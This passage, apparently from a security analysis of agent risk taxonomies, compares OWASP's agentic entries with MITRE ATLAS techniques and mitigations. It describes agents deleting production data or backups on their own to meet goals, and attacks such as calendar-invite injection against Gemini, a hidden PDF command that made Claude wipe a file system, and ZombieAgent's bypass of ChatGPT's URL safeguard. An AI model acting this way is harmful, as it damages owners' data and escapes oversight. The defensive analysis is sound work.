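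Some entries describe how an attack starts and others describe how it spreads, so one incident can fit several. OWASP's own documents classify two incidents differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an incident with Amazon's Q coding assistant to illustrate tool misuse, and one with Replit's coding agent to illustrate rogue agents. The threats document, revised the same month, lists both under supply chain attacks. Counts of incidents per entry would therefore differ between the two documents.

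### Least agency

The Top 10 introduces a principle called least agency, which Aikido, a security vendor, summarises as granting agents only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. It extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting what the agent can decide without asking and by covering the decision to use an agent at all. If a developer knows the steps of a job in advance, an ordinary program can run them and call the model only to interpret text.

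Varonis, another vendor, gives the example of a support agent that may change a delivery address and issue refunds under $25 on its own, but needs approval for larger refunds. Least privilege would let this agent's account issue refunds but not open the payroll. As usually understood, least privilege would not determine how large a refund the agent can issue on a customer's word.

The difference also matters when permissions are riskier together than alone. Suppose an agent needs to look up customers and send email. A reviewer who checks each permission separately will approve both, although together they allow the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. Under least agency, the reviewer also has to ask whether the agent should be able to look up customers and then send email without a check. The developer might then let the agent email only the address in the record it has just opened.

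Most of this was already implicit in the LLM list, which named excessive autonomy as a root cause in 2023. Least agency turns that diagnosis into a rule for designers. The rule is harder to audit than least privilege, because an administrator can list an account's permissions but has no comparable inventory of an agent's autonomy. The $25 limit suggests that designers could express autonomy as a number that software outside the model can enforce, though the limit would then be a more detailed permission.

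### Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02)

*OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, covers an agent that stays "within its authorized privileges" but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, such as deleting valuable data. The causes include prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions.

ASI02 is broader than T2, the matching item in the threats document. OWASP says T2 occurs when attackers manipulate an agent, so an agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong folder falls under ASI02 but not, strictly, under T2.

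In one of OWASP's T2 scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. The model requests the correct tool, and the account it uses is authorized to book seats. Only the number in the request is wrong, so checking whether the agent may book seats won't block the request.

OWASP's drafters tried to separate ASI02 from ASI04. M and Goodman's draft, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, which reviewers discussed on GitHub, referred readers to ASI04 if the tool itself is poisoned, impersonated or malicious. But the draft also included "tool squatting", in which an attacker registers a malicious tool to deceive agents. The finished entry has a similar overlap with ASI04. In Berenstein's summary, an agent that needs a tool called report_finance calls a malicious one called report, and data leaks. The agent has not misused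 a legitimate tool in that case, so ASI04 seems to fit it better.

Bhavsar and colleagues, who work for Galileo, a company that sells controls for agents, list the main mitigations:

- Each tool gets a profile that limits its permissions, its rate of use and the network addresses it can contact.
- A person confirms destructive or high-impact calls, ideally after seeing a dry run of what would change.
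- An "intent gate" checks each call's purpose and arguments, like the policy engine in the 2026 LLM list.
- Budgets act as circuit breakers on a tool's cost or number of calls.
- Credentials expire immediately after use.
- Full tool names and fixed versions make look-alike tools harder to pass off.

The vendor's example of a seat order shows one way to check arguments. A customer tells a software company's agent that their contract has just been renewed and asks for 500 extra seats on a premium plan they never bought. One proposed remedy is to require a confirmation token from the billing system, which records payments. The agent cannot generate this token, so it cannot complete the upgrade on the strength of the customer's message alone.

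### Leaks and changes among the ASI02 examples

The examples in an entry affect what its readers look for, so this section counts them by kind of harm in three lists: the six scenarios under T2, the eight examples in the ASI02 draft, and the seven attack patterns that Bhavsar and colleagues list for the finished entry.

An example counts as a leak if it describes protected data reaching an outsider. It counts as a state change if the agent creates, alters, deletes, buys or refunds something, or sends out harmful material. Sending stolen data counts only as a leak, since almost every theft by email would otherwise count as both. An example counts as a resource cost if the only harm is expense or lost service from overuse. Examples that describe no specific harm go in the last column.

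| List | Leak | State change | Both | Resource cost | Harm not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 scenarios | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Draft ASI02 examples | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Finished ASI02 attack patterns | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

In the T2 leak scenario, a customer service agent extracts valuable customer records and emails them out. The two state changes are the booking of the 500 seats and the mass-mailing of malicious files by a document system that an attacker has tricked. The other three scenarios describe how an attacker gets in (through poisoned memory, a poisoned database or an injected shell command) but describe the result only as "unauthorized" or "malicious".

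In one of the draft's examples, an agent leaks data through a series of permitted steps, reading a database, exporting a spreadsheet and emailing it to an outside address. Two examples involve state changes, a shell command that deletes every file it can reach and a research agent that downloads malware. An email summariser that can delete or send messages belongs to both groups, since deletion destroys mail and sending can disclose it. Another example consumes resources by calling an expensive service in a loop. The draft states no harm for tool squatting, poisoned outside data or one agent persuading another to run a privileged task.

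Three of the examples given for the finished entry are data leaks. They involve an agent that forwards the results of an internal query, the look-alike finance tool, and a coding agent allowed to use "ping", a tool that checks whether another computer responds. Berenstein explains that an attacker can make the coding agent ping a remote server repeatedly and carry data out in the DNS queries, the lookups that turn a computer's name into a network address. The one example of a state change, from Fidelis Security's account of the entry, is an order-history bot that can also issue refunds. The examples with no stated harm are a tampered tool definition, an injected document that redirects the agent, and a chain of harmless-looking calls that gets past security software.

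The classification of the last pattern, misuse of an approved tool, is debatable because Bhavsar and colleagues illustrate it with a runaway loop instead of the ping attack. On their reading, the bottom row would have two leaks and one case of excessive resource use.

The numbers are small, but neither state changes nor leaks dominate. State changes are slightly more common in the T2 scenarios and the draft, while leaks are more common in the finished attack patterns. A reader who learns the entry from its attack stories will probably think first of theft, even though the example in its scope statement is deletion.

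Accidents get less attention than either. A reviewer of the draft asked for a case with no attacker, in which an agent finds a wrong figure and edits the company's accounts to match it. None of the seven finished patterns clearly covers this case.

### Correct permissions, wrong use

Security companies often distinguish ASI02 from Excessive Agency by saying that in ASI02 an agent can have the right tools and permissions but misuse them. Snyk's training course *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* teaches that the problem arises even when the agent stays within its permissions.

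That is true, but it doesn't distinguish the two entries. "Allowed" can mean what the account has permission to do or what the job requires. An agent with too many permissions is still acting within them when it uses the ones it doesn't need, so a summariser that deletes mail fits both entries.

The drafters knew this, and when a reviewer asked whether the email summariser was just a classic permissions problem, the reply was "It is ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem". They had put the example first because they considered it one of the biggest issues in tool misuse. Summaries of the finished entry also don't clearly separate tool misuse from excess permissions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes over-privilege among the causes of ASI02, and the refund bot is a plain case of a tool that can do more than its job needs.

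The distinction does hold when the job needs every function and permission involved. A booking agent has to make bookings, and a bookkeeping agent has to edit the accounts. Neither could do its job without those tools, so the advice to minimise tools and permissions is of little further use.

Even then, the answer depends on how finely the developer defines a permission. The order for 500 seats is within a permission to book seats, but it exceeds a permission to book up to nine, and the booking system would refuse it. The same incident can therefore look like misuse before an engineer adds the limit and like excess permission afterwards. Bhavsar and colleagues acknowledge the practical problem, warning that restricting a tool by name is not enough if it can do harm with correctly formatted arguments.

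Chains of tool calls are the strongest argument for a separate entry. If an agent can query a customer database and send email, no limit on either tool alone expresses the rule that customer data must not leave the company. Besides restricting each tool's permissions, a developer needs a check that follows the data from one tool to the next.

Excessive Agency and ASI02 overlap most on autonomy. If an agent does serious damage with a legitimate tool and nothing outside the model checked the call, the failure meets OWASP's definition of excessive autonomy. A reviewer can ask whether removing a function or permission would have prevented the harm while still letting the agent do its job. If so, Excessive Agency offers the simpler fix. ASI02 is more useful for the remaining cases, where the reviewer has to examine the arguments and sequence of tool calls.

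### Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03)

Auth0 defines ASI03 as an agent borrowing too much power or using old credentials to do things it should not be able to do. In one of Berenstein's examples, an IT agent stores the login credentials it needs to install updates on a server and keeps them after the job is over. A user who is not an administrator later asks the agent to reuse the open session and create an unauthorized account, and it does.

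A test proposed during the drafting of ASI02 separates tool misuse from identity abuse when one agent gets another to act. If the first agent used a fake token or a spoofed identity, the case is identity abuse. If it only persuaded the second agent to do something that agent could already do, the case is tool misuse. If both happened, the identity breach is the primary cause.

The test is clear, but the finished list does not seem to follow it. Berenstein's other example for ASI03 closely resembles the two-agent refund proposed for the LLM list in 2026. A finance agent makes a transfer because it trusts a low-privilege agent's request. Nobody spoofs anything, so under the drafters' test this would be tool misuse. The finished list seems to classify it by whose authority lay behind the transfer, which is the question in the confused deputy problem and arguably a better test.

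Both of these examples are state changes, but OWASP's scenarios for T3, the nearest item in the threats document, mostly involve data theft. In one, an attacker keeps temporary administrator rights and extracts sensitive data. In another, the attacker moves from the personnel system to the finance system and extracts data there. In the third, a rogue agent with inherited credentials either steals data or makes unauthorized transactions. Misused identity can lead to either harm, depending on what the misused account can do.

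For T3, OWASP recommends narrow permissions, checks at the time of access, and audits of privileged operations. It also says agents should delegate privileges to each other only through predefined workflows. OWASP further advises checking that the user behind a request is allowed to perform the action, which would stop both the transfer and the new account. Ending the IT agent's session when the updates finish would stop only the new account.

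### Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05)

ASI05 concerns agents that write and run code. Auth0 describes a command that lets an attacker take over a server, but the entry also covers accidents. In Berenstein's example, a coding agent that repairs its own mistakes generates shell commands to fix a build error. Nobody reviews the commands, and they delete live production data.

ASI05 is hard to distinguish from tool misuse (ASI02). The draft of ASI02 and Berenstein's examples for ASI05 include the same shell command for deleting files. One workable way to separate them is by who wrote the operation. If a developer wrote a refund tool and the model only fills in the amount, a bad refund is tool misuse. If the model supplies the commands themselves, the case belongs under ASI05. A shell tool fits both descriptions because the argument the model supplies is itself a program.

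The division affects the choice of controls. A developer can set a maximum refund but cannot list every harmful program in advance. OWASP's measures for T11, the corresponding threat, therefore focus on containment. They include restricting the agent's permission to generate code, running the code in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems), monitoring it, and having a person review any code that runs with elevated privileges.

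Sandboxing is limited because some code has to affect the real system. In OWASP's T11 scenario, an attacker manipulates an agent into writing scripts for Terraform, a program that sets up cloud infrastructure. Hidden commands in the scripts extract secrets and turn off logging, so one script both leaks data and changes the system's state. A trial run in a sandbox might reveal the commands, but the company eventually has to run the approved script on its own infrastructure, and someone has to notice the commands before then.

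### Cascading Failures (ASI08)

In a cascading failure, a fault in one agent spreads through others and grows. Berenstein's example is a trading system in which an attacker poisons a market analysis agent so that it inflates the risk limits. A second agent sets larger positions based on those limits, and a third makes the trades. The company suffers massive losses while its compliance tools detect only valid activity.

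ASI08 covers how a fault spreads between agents, while the origin of the fault usually belongs to another entry. Here the origin could be memory poisoning (ASI06), depending on how the attacker reached the first agent. ASI08 also differs from insecure communication (ASI07), because the agents pass on genuine messages with bad numbers in them, so nobody needs to intercept or fake a message.

This entry is mainly about state changes, at least in Berenstein's examples. In the other example, a poisoned planning agent authorizes extra permissions, and a deployment agent then sets up expensive infrastructure with a backdoor. A leak could follow through the backdoor, but only after these changes.

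For cascading hallucinations, OWASP's threats document recommends checking AI-generated information against several sources and validating it again before anyone uses it for a critical decision. OWASP acknowledges that this has the same scaling problem as human review. For poisoned communication, it suggests requiring several agents to agree on the most important decisions.

Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all rely on the same bad data. In the trading example, the downstream agents would presumably agree that the larger positions were within the limits, because the attacker had changed the limits. A cap on total exposure would be more reliable if it is in software the agents cannot alter.

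### Rogue Agents (ASI10)

Microsoft summarises ASI10 as agents "drifting or being compromised" in ways that cause harm beyond their intended scope. The threats document lists these possibilities separately, with misaligned behaviour that can arise without malicious input under T7 and malicious or compromised agents within a group under T13. The Top 10 combines them, although a drifting agent and a hostile one need different investigations.

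In Berenstein's example of drift, a company tells an agent to minimise cloud storage costs, and the agent learns that deleting production backups is the most efficient way to do it. The agent meets its target but destroys the company's means of recovering from a disaster, without any attacker or data leak being involved.

This case differs from goal hijacking (ASI01) because there is no attacker. It is harder to distinguish from tool misuse (ASI02), since misalignment can also cause ASI02 and the deletion is an unsafe use of a legitimate tool. The most natural reading is that ASI10 describes an agent's conduct over time and ASI02 describes particular calls. An investigator who has seen only one deletion could reasonably choose either category.

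For T13, OWASP recommends policy limits on autonomy, continuous monitoring, controlled hosting and regular red teaming. It notes that no cryptographic method can yet attest to an LLM's integrity. For T7, it adds training models to refuse harmful tasks, requiring human confirmation of high-risk actions and using techniques to detect deception, but it says work on this threat is at an early stage.

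Monitoring may be too slow for the storage agent, because the falling costs look like success until somebody needs a backup. The agent probably needs permission to delete some files, but not production backups. Blocking its account from deleting the backups would protect them even if nobody noticed the drift.

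## MITRE ATLAS: attacks through an agent's tools

MITRE's ATLAS sorts its entries by what an adversary wants, so it covers an attacker who gets an agent to delete backups but not an agent that deletes them to save money. The details below come from version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026), which appears to be the current release. Its newest entries date from July 31.

### Aims and means

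ATLAS groups attackers' aims into 16 tactics, listed roughly in the order of an attack, from gathering information about the target to stealing data or doing damage. Techniques are the means of achieving those aims. One technique can serve several tactics, and some techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants.

Two ATLAS tactics closely match the division between leaks and unauthorized state changes. Under Exfiltration, the adversary tries to steal information. Under Impact, the adversary tries to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" the victim's AI systems and data, which MITRE explains as disrupting availability or compromising integrity. ATLAS is clearer than OWASP's two lists on this point because neither list has a heading specifically for unauthorized changes.

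OWASP's mail assistant illustrates the difference. The attacker's email counts as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093), and the model falls to an indirect LLM Prompt Injection (T0051.001) when it reads the message. Those steps are the same whatever the attacker wants. The later ones depend on the aim:

| What the attacker gets the assistant to do | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
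| Search the inbox for sensitive mail | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) | Collection |
| Forward the results to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Exfiltration |
| Delete the inbox | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) | Impact |

ATLAS numbers have four digits and no connection with OWASP's T1 to T17.

### Why ATLAS has no entry for excessive agency

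Excessive agency is a weakness in the victim's system, so it doesn't fit naturally into a catalogue of what attackers do. Such a catalogue can still describe how attackers exploit it.

The idea still appears in the descriptions. MITRE notes under AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) that an agent may have tools its users cannot reach directly, and that an attacker can use them through the agent, which is another example of the confused deputy. In describing the Lateral Movement tactic, which covers an attacker's spread from one system to others, MITRE adds that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

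Two of OWASP's root causes, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, have obvious counterparts among the 37 mitigations in ATLAS, which include least privilege and human approval. The mitigations only partly cover excessive functionality. MITRE tells developers to give an agent access only to the tools its task requires, but not to remove unneeded functions from those tools. A developer who followed ATLAS alone could therefore keep a mail-reading tool that can also send messages, and rely on the account's permissions to block sending.

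### Three techniques that use an agent's tools

| | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker does** | Gets an agent to call the tools it has | Sends data out through a tool that can write | Destroys data through a tool that can make changes |
| **Tactics** | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Exfiltration | Impact |
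| **Maturity label** | Demonstrated | Realized | Realized |
| **Date of creation** | October 2023 | September 2025 | November 2025 |

T0053 is the general case. It was previously called LLM Plugin Compromise, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The new name is better because the old one suggested that the attacker had broken into the plugin. In most of the attacks described so far, the tool works as its developer built it and the attacker controls only the request.

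According to MITRE, an attacker can use T0053 to call connected services with the agent's privileges, retrieve sensitive information, or run arbitrary commands if the agent has a tool for that. The definition also covers indirect calls. For example, an agent might open a deep link, a link that starts an installed app at a particular function, and the app might act without the usual confirmation from the user. In one ATLAS case study, researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the instructions entered the conversation, and an ordinary reply such as "Thanks" triggered them. One version of the attack opened Zoom on the victim's device and streamed video to the attacker's meeting.

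The three tactics that T0053 serves are steps toward a harm, so a full description of an attack needs a second entry for the result. Execution also fits some tool calls poorly. MITRE defines that tactic as running malicious code, but a fraudulent refund runs the company's own code, and only the request is malicious.

In T0086, the attacker gets sensitive information into a tool's inputs, and the tool delivers it to a place the attacker controls, such as an inbox, a document or a server. MITRE lists sending email, editing documents, updating customer records and generating images as variants. Zenity, an agent security company, demonstrated the email variant in 2025 on a customer service agent it had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent read incoming requests, looked up each customer's history and emailed the details to a suitable consultant. The researchers first used injected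 prompts to find out which data sources and tools the agent had. They then wrote a prompt that made it retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the issue, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

The agent in this attack needed to look up customers and send email, so removing either tool would have broken it. Limiting the addresses it could email would have been a better fix.

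In T0101, an attacker interrupts access to systems and services by using a tool "capable of performing mutative operations" to destroy data, either on particular systems or across a network. In an October 2024 demonstration that closely fits this description, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid text in a PDF and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to work with the file while Claude had control of a computer. In the hidden text, they claimed that the computer was a virtual environment for safely testing dangerous commands, and they included a command, which they encoded to disguise it. Claude ran the command, which deleted the computer's file system.

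### Writing in order to steal

T0086 and T0101 require almost the same kind of tool, since "write operations" and "mutative operations" both mean that the tool can change something. MITRE classifies them separately because the attackers have different goals, which makes sense if the purpose is to describe an attack. For example, emailing out a customer list adds a message to an outbox, but the harm is the disclosure of the list.

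A defender reading logs has a harder time classifying an agent's tool call, because the log records the call but not its purpose. Suppose an agent changes the notes field of a customer record. An attacker may be hiding stolen data there to collect later, which would be T0086, or may be falsifying the record, which is harder to classify. The first investigator to see the change can't know which it is.

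The condition that the tool must be able to write is also too narrow for some attacks in MITRE's own file. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from constructing new web addresses, since an address can carry stolen data. The researchers got around this by giving ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and telling it to open them in the order that spelled out the data. Each step was a request to read a page. A reviewer could interpret "write" broadly enough to include any outgoing request, but a developer who took T0086 literally might conclude that an agent limited to reading the web was safe from this technique.

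MITRE has a separate technique, LLM Response Rendering (T0077), for leaks that involve no tool, such as those through the automatically loaded images described earlier.

### What the maturity labels show

ATLAS labels the maturity of every technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The names suggest a scale from attacks that should work, through attacks that researchers have shown to work, to attacks that real adversaries have used. MITRE lists a filter for these labels among the products of Secure AI, a project it ran with industry to expand ATLAS.

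The ATLAS file contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE classes 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. Only two of the incidents depend on an agent's tools. In one, an unknown attacker published a fake version of a tool for Postmark, an email delivery service, and later updated it to send the attacker a blind copy of every message. In the other, someone inserted a prompt into an extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing an agent to delete files and cloud resources.

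These are probably why T0086 and T0101 are labeled Realized. If so, the label is a weaker claim for destruction than for theft. Amazon's cloud division said that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so a real attacker tried the technique but destroyed nothing.

The two incidents may explain why T0053 is only Demonstrated, even though stealing data by invoking a tool necessarily involves invoking one. Neither attacker took over an agent that the victim was already using. The Postmark attacker did not need to control anyone's agent, because users called the tool themselves in their normal work. In the Amazon case, the code was meant to launch a new agent on the victim's machine, which MITRE treats as a separate technique, Deploy AI Agent (T0103). On this reading the labels are consistent, but they are a poor guide to what a company should expect, because the exercises against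 Copilot Studio, Gemini and ChatGPT all did take over a working agent.

### Everything under Impact

Nine techniques serve the Impact tactic. Three of them have sub-techniques, ten in all.

| Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Evade AI Model (T0015) | Gets a model to misjudge an input |
| Denial of service (T0029) | Overloads an AI service |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) | Makes a model's results worse with misleading inputs |
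| Attacks on cost (T0034) | Runs up the owner's bill with too many queries, expensive queries, or an agent's unnecessary tool calls |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (T0046) | Wastes reviewers' time with false alarms or requests for approval |
| External Harms (T0048) | Causes financial, reputational, societal or user harm, or steals AI intellectual property |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | Corrupts part of a dataset to make it less useful or less trusted |
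| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) | Destroys data through an agent's tool |
| Machine Compromise (T0112) | Takes over a computer through an agent running on it, or through malware in a file such as a model |

Much of this list predates agents. Several entries concern models that sort or score things, such as malware detectors, where the damage is wrong answers.

External Harms is the broadest entry, and it differs in kind from the others. It covers harm outside the system that the attacker has got into, and its five sub-techniques are all outcomes:

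- Financial Harm is a loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay.
- Reputational Harm is a loss of public trust in an organization.
- Societal Harm reaches the general public or a vulnerable group. MITRE's example is children seeing vulgar content.
- User Harm falls on individual victims instead of the organization, and can itself be financial or reputational.
- AI Intellectual Property Theft is the loss of something like a model or a proprietary training set.

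A fraudulent refund would go under Financial Harm if the company bears the loss. If an agent made a payment from a customer's own account, User Harm would fit better. Neither label describes how the attacker caused the harm, as a technique should, so the analyst has to add T0053.

The last sub-technique is a leak, but MITRE files it under Impact because of the economic damage. Impact therefore covers more than changes, and Exfiltration likewise covers more than reads.

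### The altered record

In its description of the Impact tactic, MITRE says business processes "can look fine, but may have been altered" to suit the adversary. This describes one of the worst things an agent could do. Suppose an injected instruction makes a bookkeeping agent replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Nothing disappears or stops working, but the company pays the supplier's next invoice to the attacker.

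None of the techniques under Impact covers falsifying a record. Data Destruction does not apply because the record still exists and is available. Erode Dataset Integrity comes closer, since it involves manipulating data, but MITRE describes an attacker who wants people to lose trust in a dataset and waste time correcting it. An attacker who changes a bank account number needs people to keep trusting the record. Financial Harm covers the stolen money but not the false entry, and it would not apply if the attacker changed a medical record or an exam result.

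MITRE lists AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) under another tactic, Persistence, which covers ways of keeping a foothold. In this technique, the attacker alters data in databases and business applications to mislead an agent that will read it later. In the case discussed here, by contrast, the agent would make the false entry, and the victim would be whoever relied on it.

In a similar MITRE case study, two people in China fooled a facial recognition system, got into a local government's tax system and sent out fraudulent invoices, collecting $77 million. MITRE records the final step as Financial Harm. By that precedent, the bank account case would be T0053 followed by Financial Harm.

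MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, has for years had a technique for this called Data Manipulation, which covers inserting, deleting or altering data to influence an outcome or hide the attacker's actions. The main difference from ATLAS is that ATT&CK treats the false entry itself as the attack, whether or not it has financial consequences. MITRE could reasonably reply that the two catalogues are meant to be used together, and its case studies do combine attacks on AI with conventional ones. The boundary between them is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK, released on October 13, added techniques that focus on AI or use it.

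But the same reply would apply to deletion, since ATT&CK also has a technique called Data Destruction, and MITRE still gave destruction through an agent's tool its own entry. An equivalent entry for manipulation would be a small addition and would remind defenders to look for less obvious changes. Employees will probably report a missing folder within a day, but a false account number can go unnoticed until the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

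Some of SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini are hard to classify for the same reason. Besides deleting calendar events, the researchers created new ones and operated the windows, boiler and lights in a connected home. Creating an event and opening a window are both unauthorized state changes, but neither destroys data.

### Counting techniques for theft and for damage

ATLAS has more agent techniques for theft than for damage, but the size of the gap depends on which entries count as agent techniques. MITRE marks each entry with the kinds of system it applies to, including "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". The strict count below includes only entries marked for agentic AI alone. The wider count adds entries marked for both generative and agentic AI. Both count sub-techniques separately, and both class an entry as theft if it serves the Collection, Credential Access or Exfiltration tactics.

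| Counting rule | Theft | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI only | 4 | 3 |
| Agentic AI only, plus generative and agentic AI together | 10 | 3 |

The four strict theft entries cover taking credentials from an agent's configuration (T0083), collecting data through its tools (T0085.001), sending data out through them (T0086), and searching them for credentials (T0098). The three Impact entries cover wasteful tool calls (T0034.002), data destruction (T0101), and taking over a computer through a local agent (T0112.000).

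The strict count makes the catalogue look more balanced than it is. Wasteful tool calls cost money but need not alter any record, and an attacker who takes over a computer may well use it to steal. Of the three, only T0101 is specifically about changing the victim's data. The wider count may overstate the imbalance, because it includes attacks that work on a plain chatbot, such as extracting its hidden instructions. T0053 is in neither column, although it can lead to either harm.

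On either count, a team that uses ATLAS as a checklist will spend more of its time on theft. This emphasis partly reflects the order in which MITRE added entries, and it doesn't mean that theft is more common or more serious.

### How the agent techniques arrived

Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. The data file has exactly 14 entries dated September 30, 2025, which are almost certainly the same ones. Four are ways to plant something lasting in an agent's memory, conversation or configuration. Another four are ways to find out what an agent knows, which tools it has and what triggers it. The other six, including T0086, are ways to steal credentials or data, and none of the 14 falls under the Impact tactic.

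MITRE added T0101 eight weeks later, on November 25, which was 13 months after HiddenLayer's demonstration and four months after the attempt on Amazon's extension. It added the other two agent-only entries under Impact in March 2026. ATLAS therefore had no entries specific to damage by agents at first, but MITRE added them fairly quickly.

Zenity says the first 14 entries draw on its own research and other published work, and the best-known attacks at the time ended in stolen data. Researchers can demonstrate theft by showing the stolen records at a conference, but few companies would let them delete data for a demonstration. Zenity also had a commercial reason to get agent attacks into a catalogue that its customers use. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and most have since gained case studies from other companies.

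Writing about the first ATLAS update of 2026, Zenity argues that agents that browse the web lack human scepticism and may obey a malicious instruction if it seems to fit the task. Companies already use these agents for procurement and resolving support tickets, according to Zenity, and both jobs involve changing records.

In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied ATLAS to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and connect to their chat apps. The team mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on (MITRE, 2026). Blocking one chokepoint can stop several attacks, even if they begin in different ways.

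The four OpenClaw case studies that MITRE added that month, all exercises, begin very differently:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some with no login, and got one assistant to run commands.
- The same researcher published a poisoned add-on, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours.
- Another team built a link that stole the victim's login token when clicked, switched off the assistant's requests for confirmation and ran commands on the computer.
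- HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions, so that an attacker could keep sending the assistant new orders.

In all four, the attacker gets the assistant or its host computer to run commands, so restricting that ability is an obvious defense however the attacker gets in. MITRE singles out OpenClaw because it can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. OWASP would call this an autonomy problem and treat it as a weakness to fix, while ATLAS treats it as background to the attacks.

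### Mitigations for agent tools

MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it is meant to counter. The table below lists the mitigations most relevant to tools. The last column gives a judgement on each mitigation for an accident in which an agent misreads its owner's request and starts deleting the wrong files.

| Mitigation | What MITRE recommends | Would it help against a mistaken deletion? |
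|---|---|---|
| Permissions for agents and tools (M0026, M0027, M0028) | Least privilege, with an agent never having more access than the user it acts for | Yes, if the agent has no need to delete those files |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) | A person approves actions, with more scrutiny where the consequences are greater | Yes, if the person notices |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (M0030) | Block automatic tool calls, or ask the user, once untrusted data has reached the model | Only if the developer follows the further advice to always confirm high-consequence actions |
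| Segmentation of AI Agent Components (M0032) | Sandboxes, isolation and limits on the rate of tool calls | It limits the damage |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (M0033) | Checks, outside the agent, on what goes into and comes out of tools | Only if the request breaks a rule |
| Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (M0036) | Caps on steps, tool calls, delegation and spending | It limits the damage |

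MITRE says that a shared tool should take on the identity and restrictions of the agent that calls it, and that an agent acting for a user should have no permission the user lacks. If the finance agent in the two-agent refund case had only the customer's permissions, it could not issue the refund.

MITRE links mitigations to techniques inconsistently. It links M0030 to data destruction (T0101), but it links segmentation and validation to T0053 and T0086 and not to T0101. This looks like an oversight, because a sandbox would limit deletion at least as well as it would limit theft. A reader who starts from T0053 will still find these controls, but one who looks up only data destruction may miss them.

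MITRE's advice on red teaming, added in July 2026, has a similar gap because it includes no specific test for T0101. It suggests testing for data leakage by planting fake secrets and trying to extract them. For T0053, it suggests trying to chain tools into harmful actions, which could include a deletion. A tester could plant disposable files as easily as fake secrets and see whether the agent can be persuaded to delete them. MITRE (2026) began its work on simulating attacks with scenarios that included prompt injection against company chatbots.

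Recovery gets the least attention. None of the 37 mitigations recommends backing up the owner's data that an agent can change, although MITRE does recommend keeping known good versions of the agent's own memory and restoring them after an attack. OWASP's 2025 entry also omitted backups of the owner's data.

ATLAS is more useful on how attackers get past these defences, because it lists each method as a separate technique. An attacker can overwhelm a reviewer with requests (T0046) or change the agent's settings so that it no longer asks for approval (T0081). M0030 is weak if a system blocks tool calls only in the turn when untrusted text arrives, because the attacker can tell the model to wait until the next turn, a technique called Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094). The researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red demonstrated this on Gemini in February 2024, and SafeBreach's "Thanks"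 worked in much the same way. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the restriction in place for as long as the untrusted text remains in the conversation.

Approval also fails if the tool is malicious. In the Postmark attack, a user could read a draft carefully, approve it and still send a copy to the attacker, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards.

### Accidents without an adversary

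A mistaken deletion falls outside ATLAS because no adversary is pursuing a tactic. ATLAS's case studies follow the same rule, including the attempt on Amazon's extension but not the Replit incident that OWASP uses to illustrate rogue agents.

OWASP accepts hallucination as a trigger of excessive agency in its own right, but ATLAS covers it only when someone exploits it. For example, an attacker can ask a model for software recommendations, note the names of packages that do not exist (T0062), and publish malicious packages under those names (T0060). If no attacker is involved and an agent breaks its owner's program while trying to install a package it invented, nothing in ATLAS applies.

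MITRE could defend this choice by arguing that a catalogue of attacks is useful because attackers plan, adapt and repeat what works, which accidents do not. Accidents can be recorded elsewhere, including in the AI Incident Database, which MITRE cites in its own entries. MITRE could also point out that most of its controls work whatever the cause. For example, denying an agent's account the right to delete files protects them whether the agent is confused or hijacked.

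The first two points are convincing, but the table of mitigations shows that the third is only partly right. M0030 is one of the few controls that MITRE links to data destruction, and it applies mainly when untrusted data arrives. When the owner's own vague instruction causes the deletion, the conversation may contain no untrusted data, so the agent can go ahead without asking. Validation can also miss the mistake, because a mistaken request to delete a folder can be well formed.

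A company that uses ATLAS to check whether its threat model is complete, as Onyx Security recommends, will therefore find good coverage of how an attacker might misuse its agent, but will need other sources for the harm the agent might cause when no one is attacking it.

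## Google: rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure

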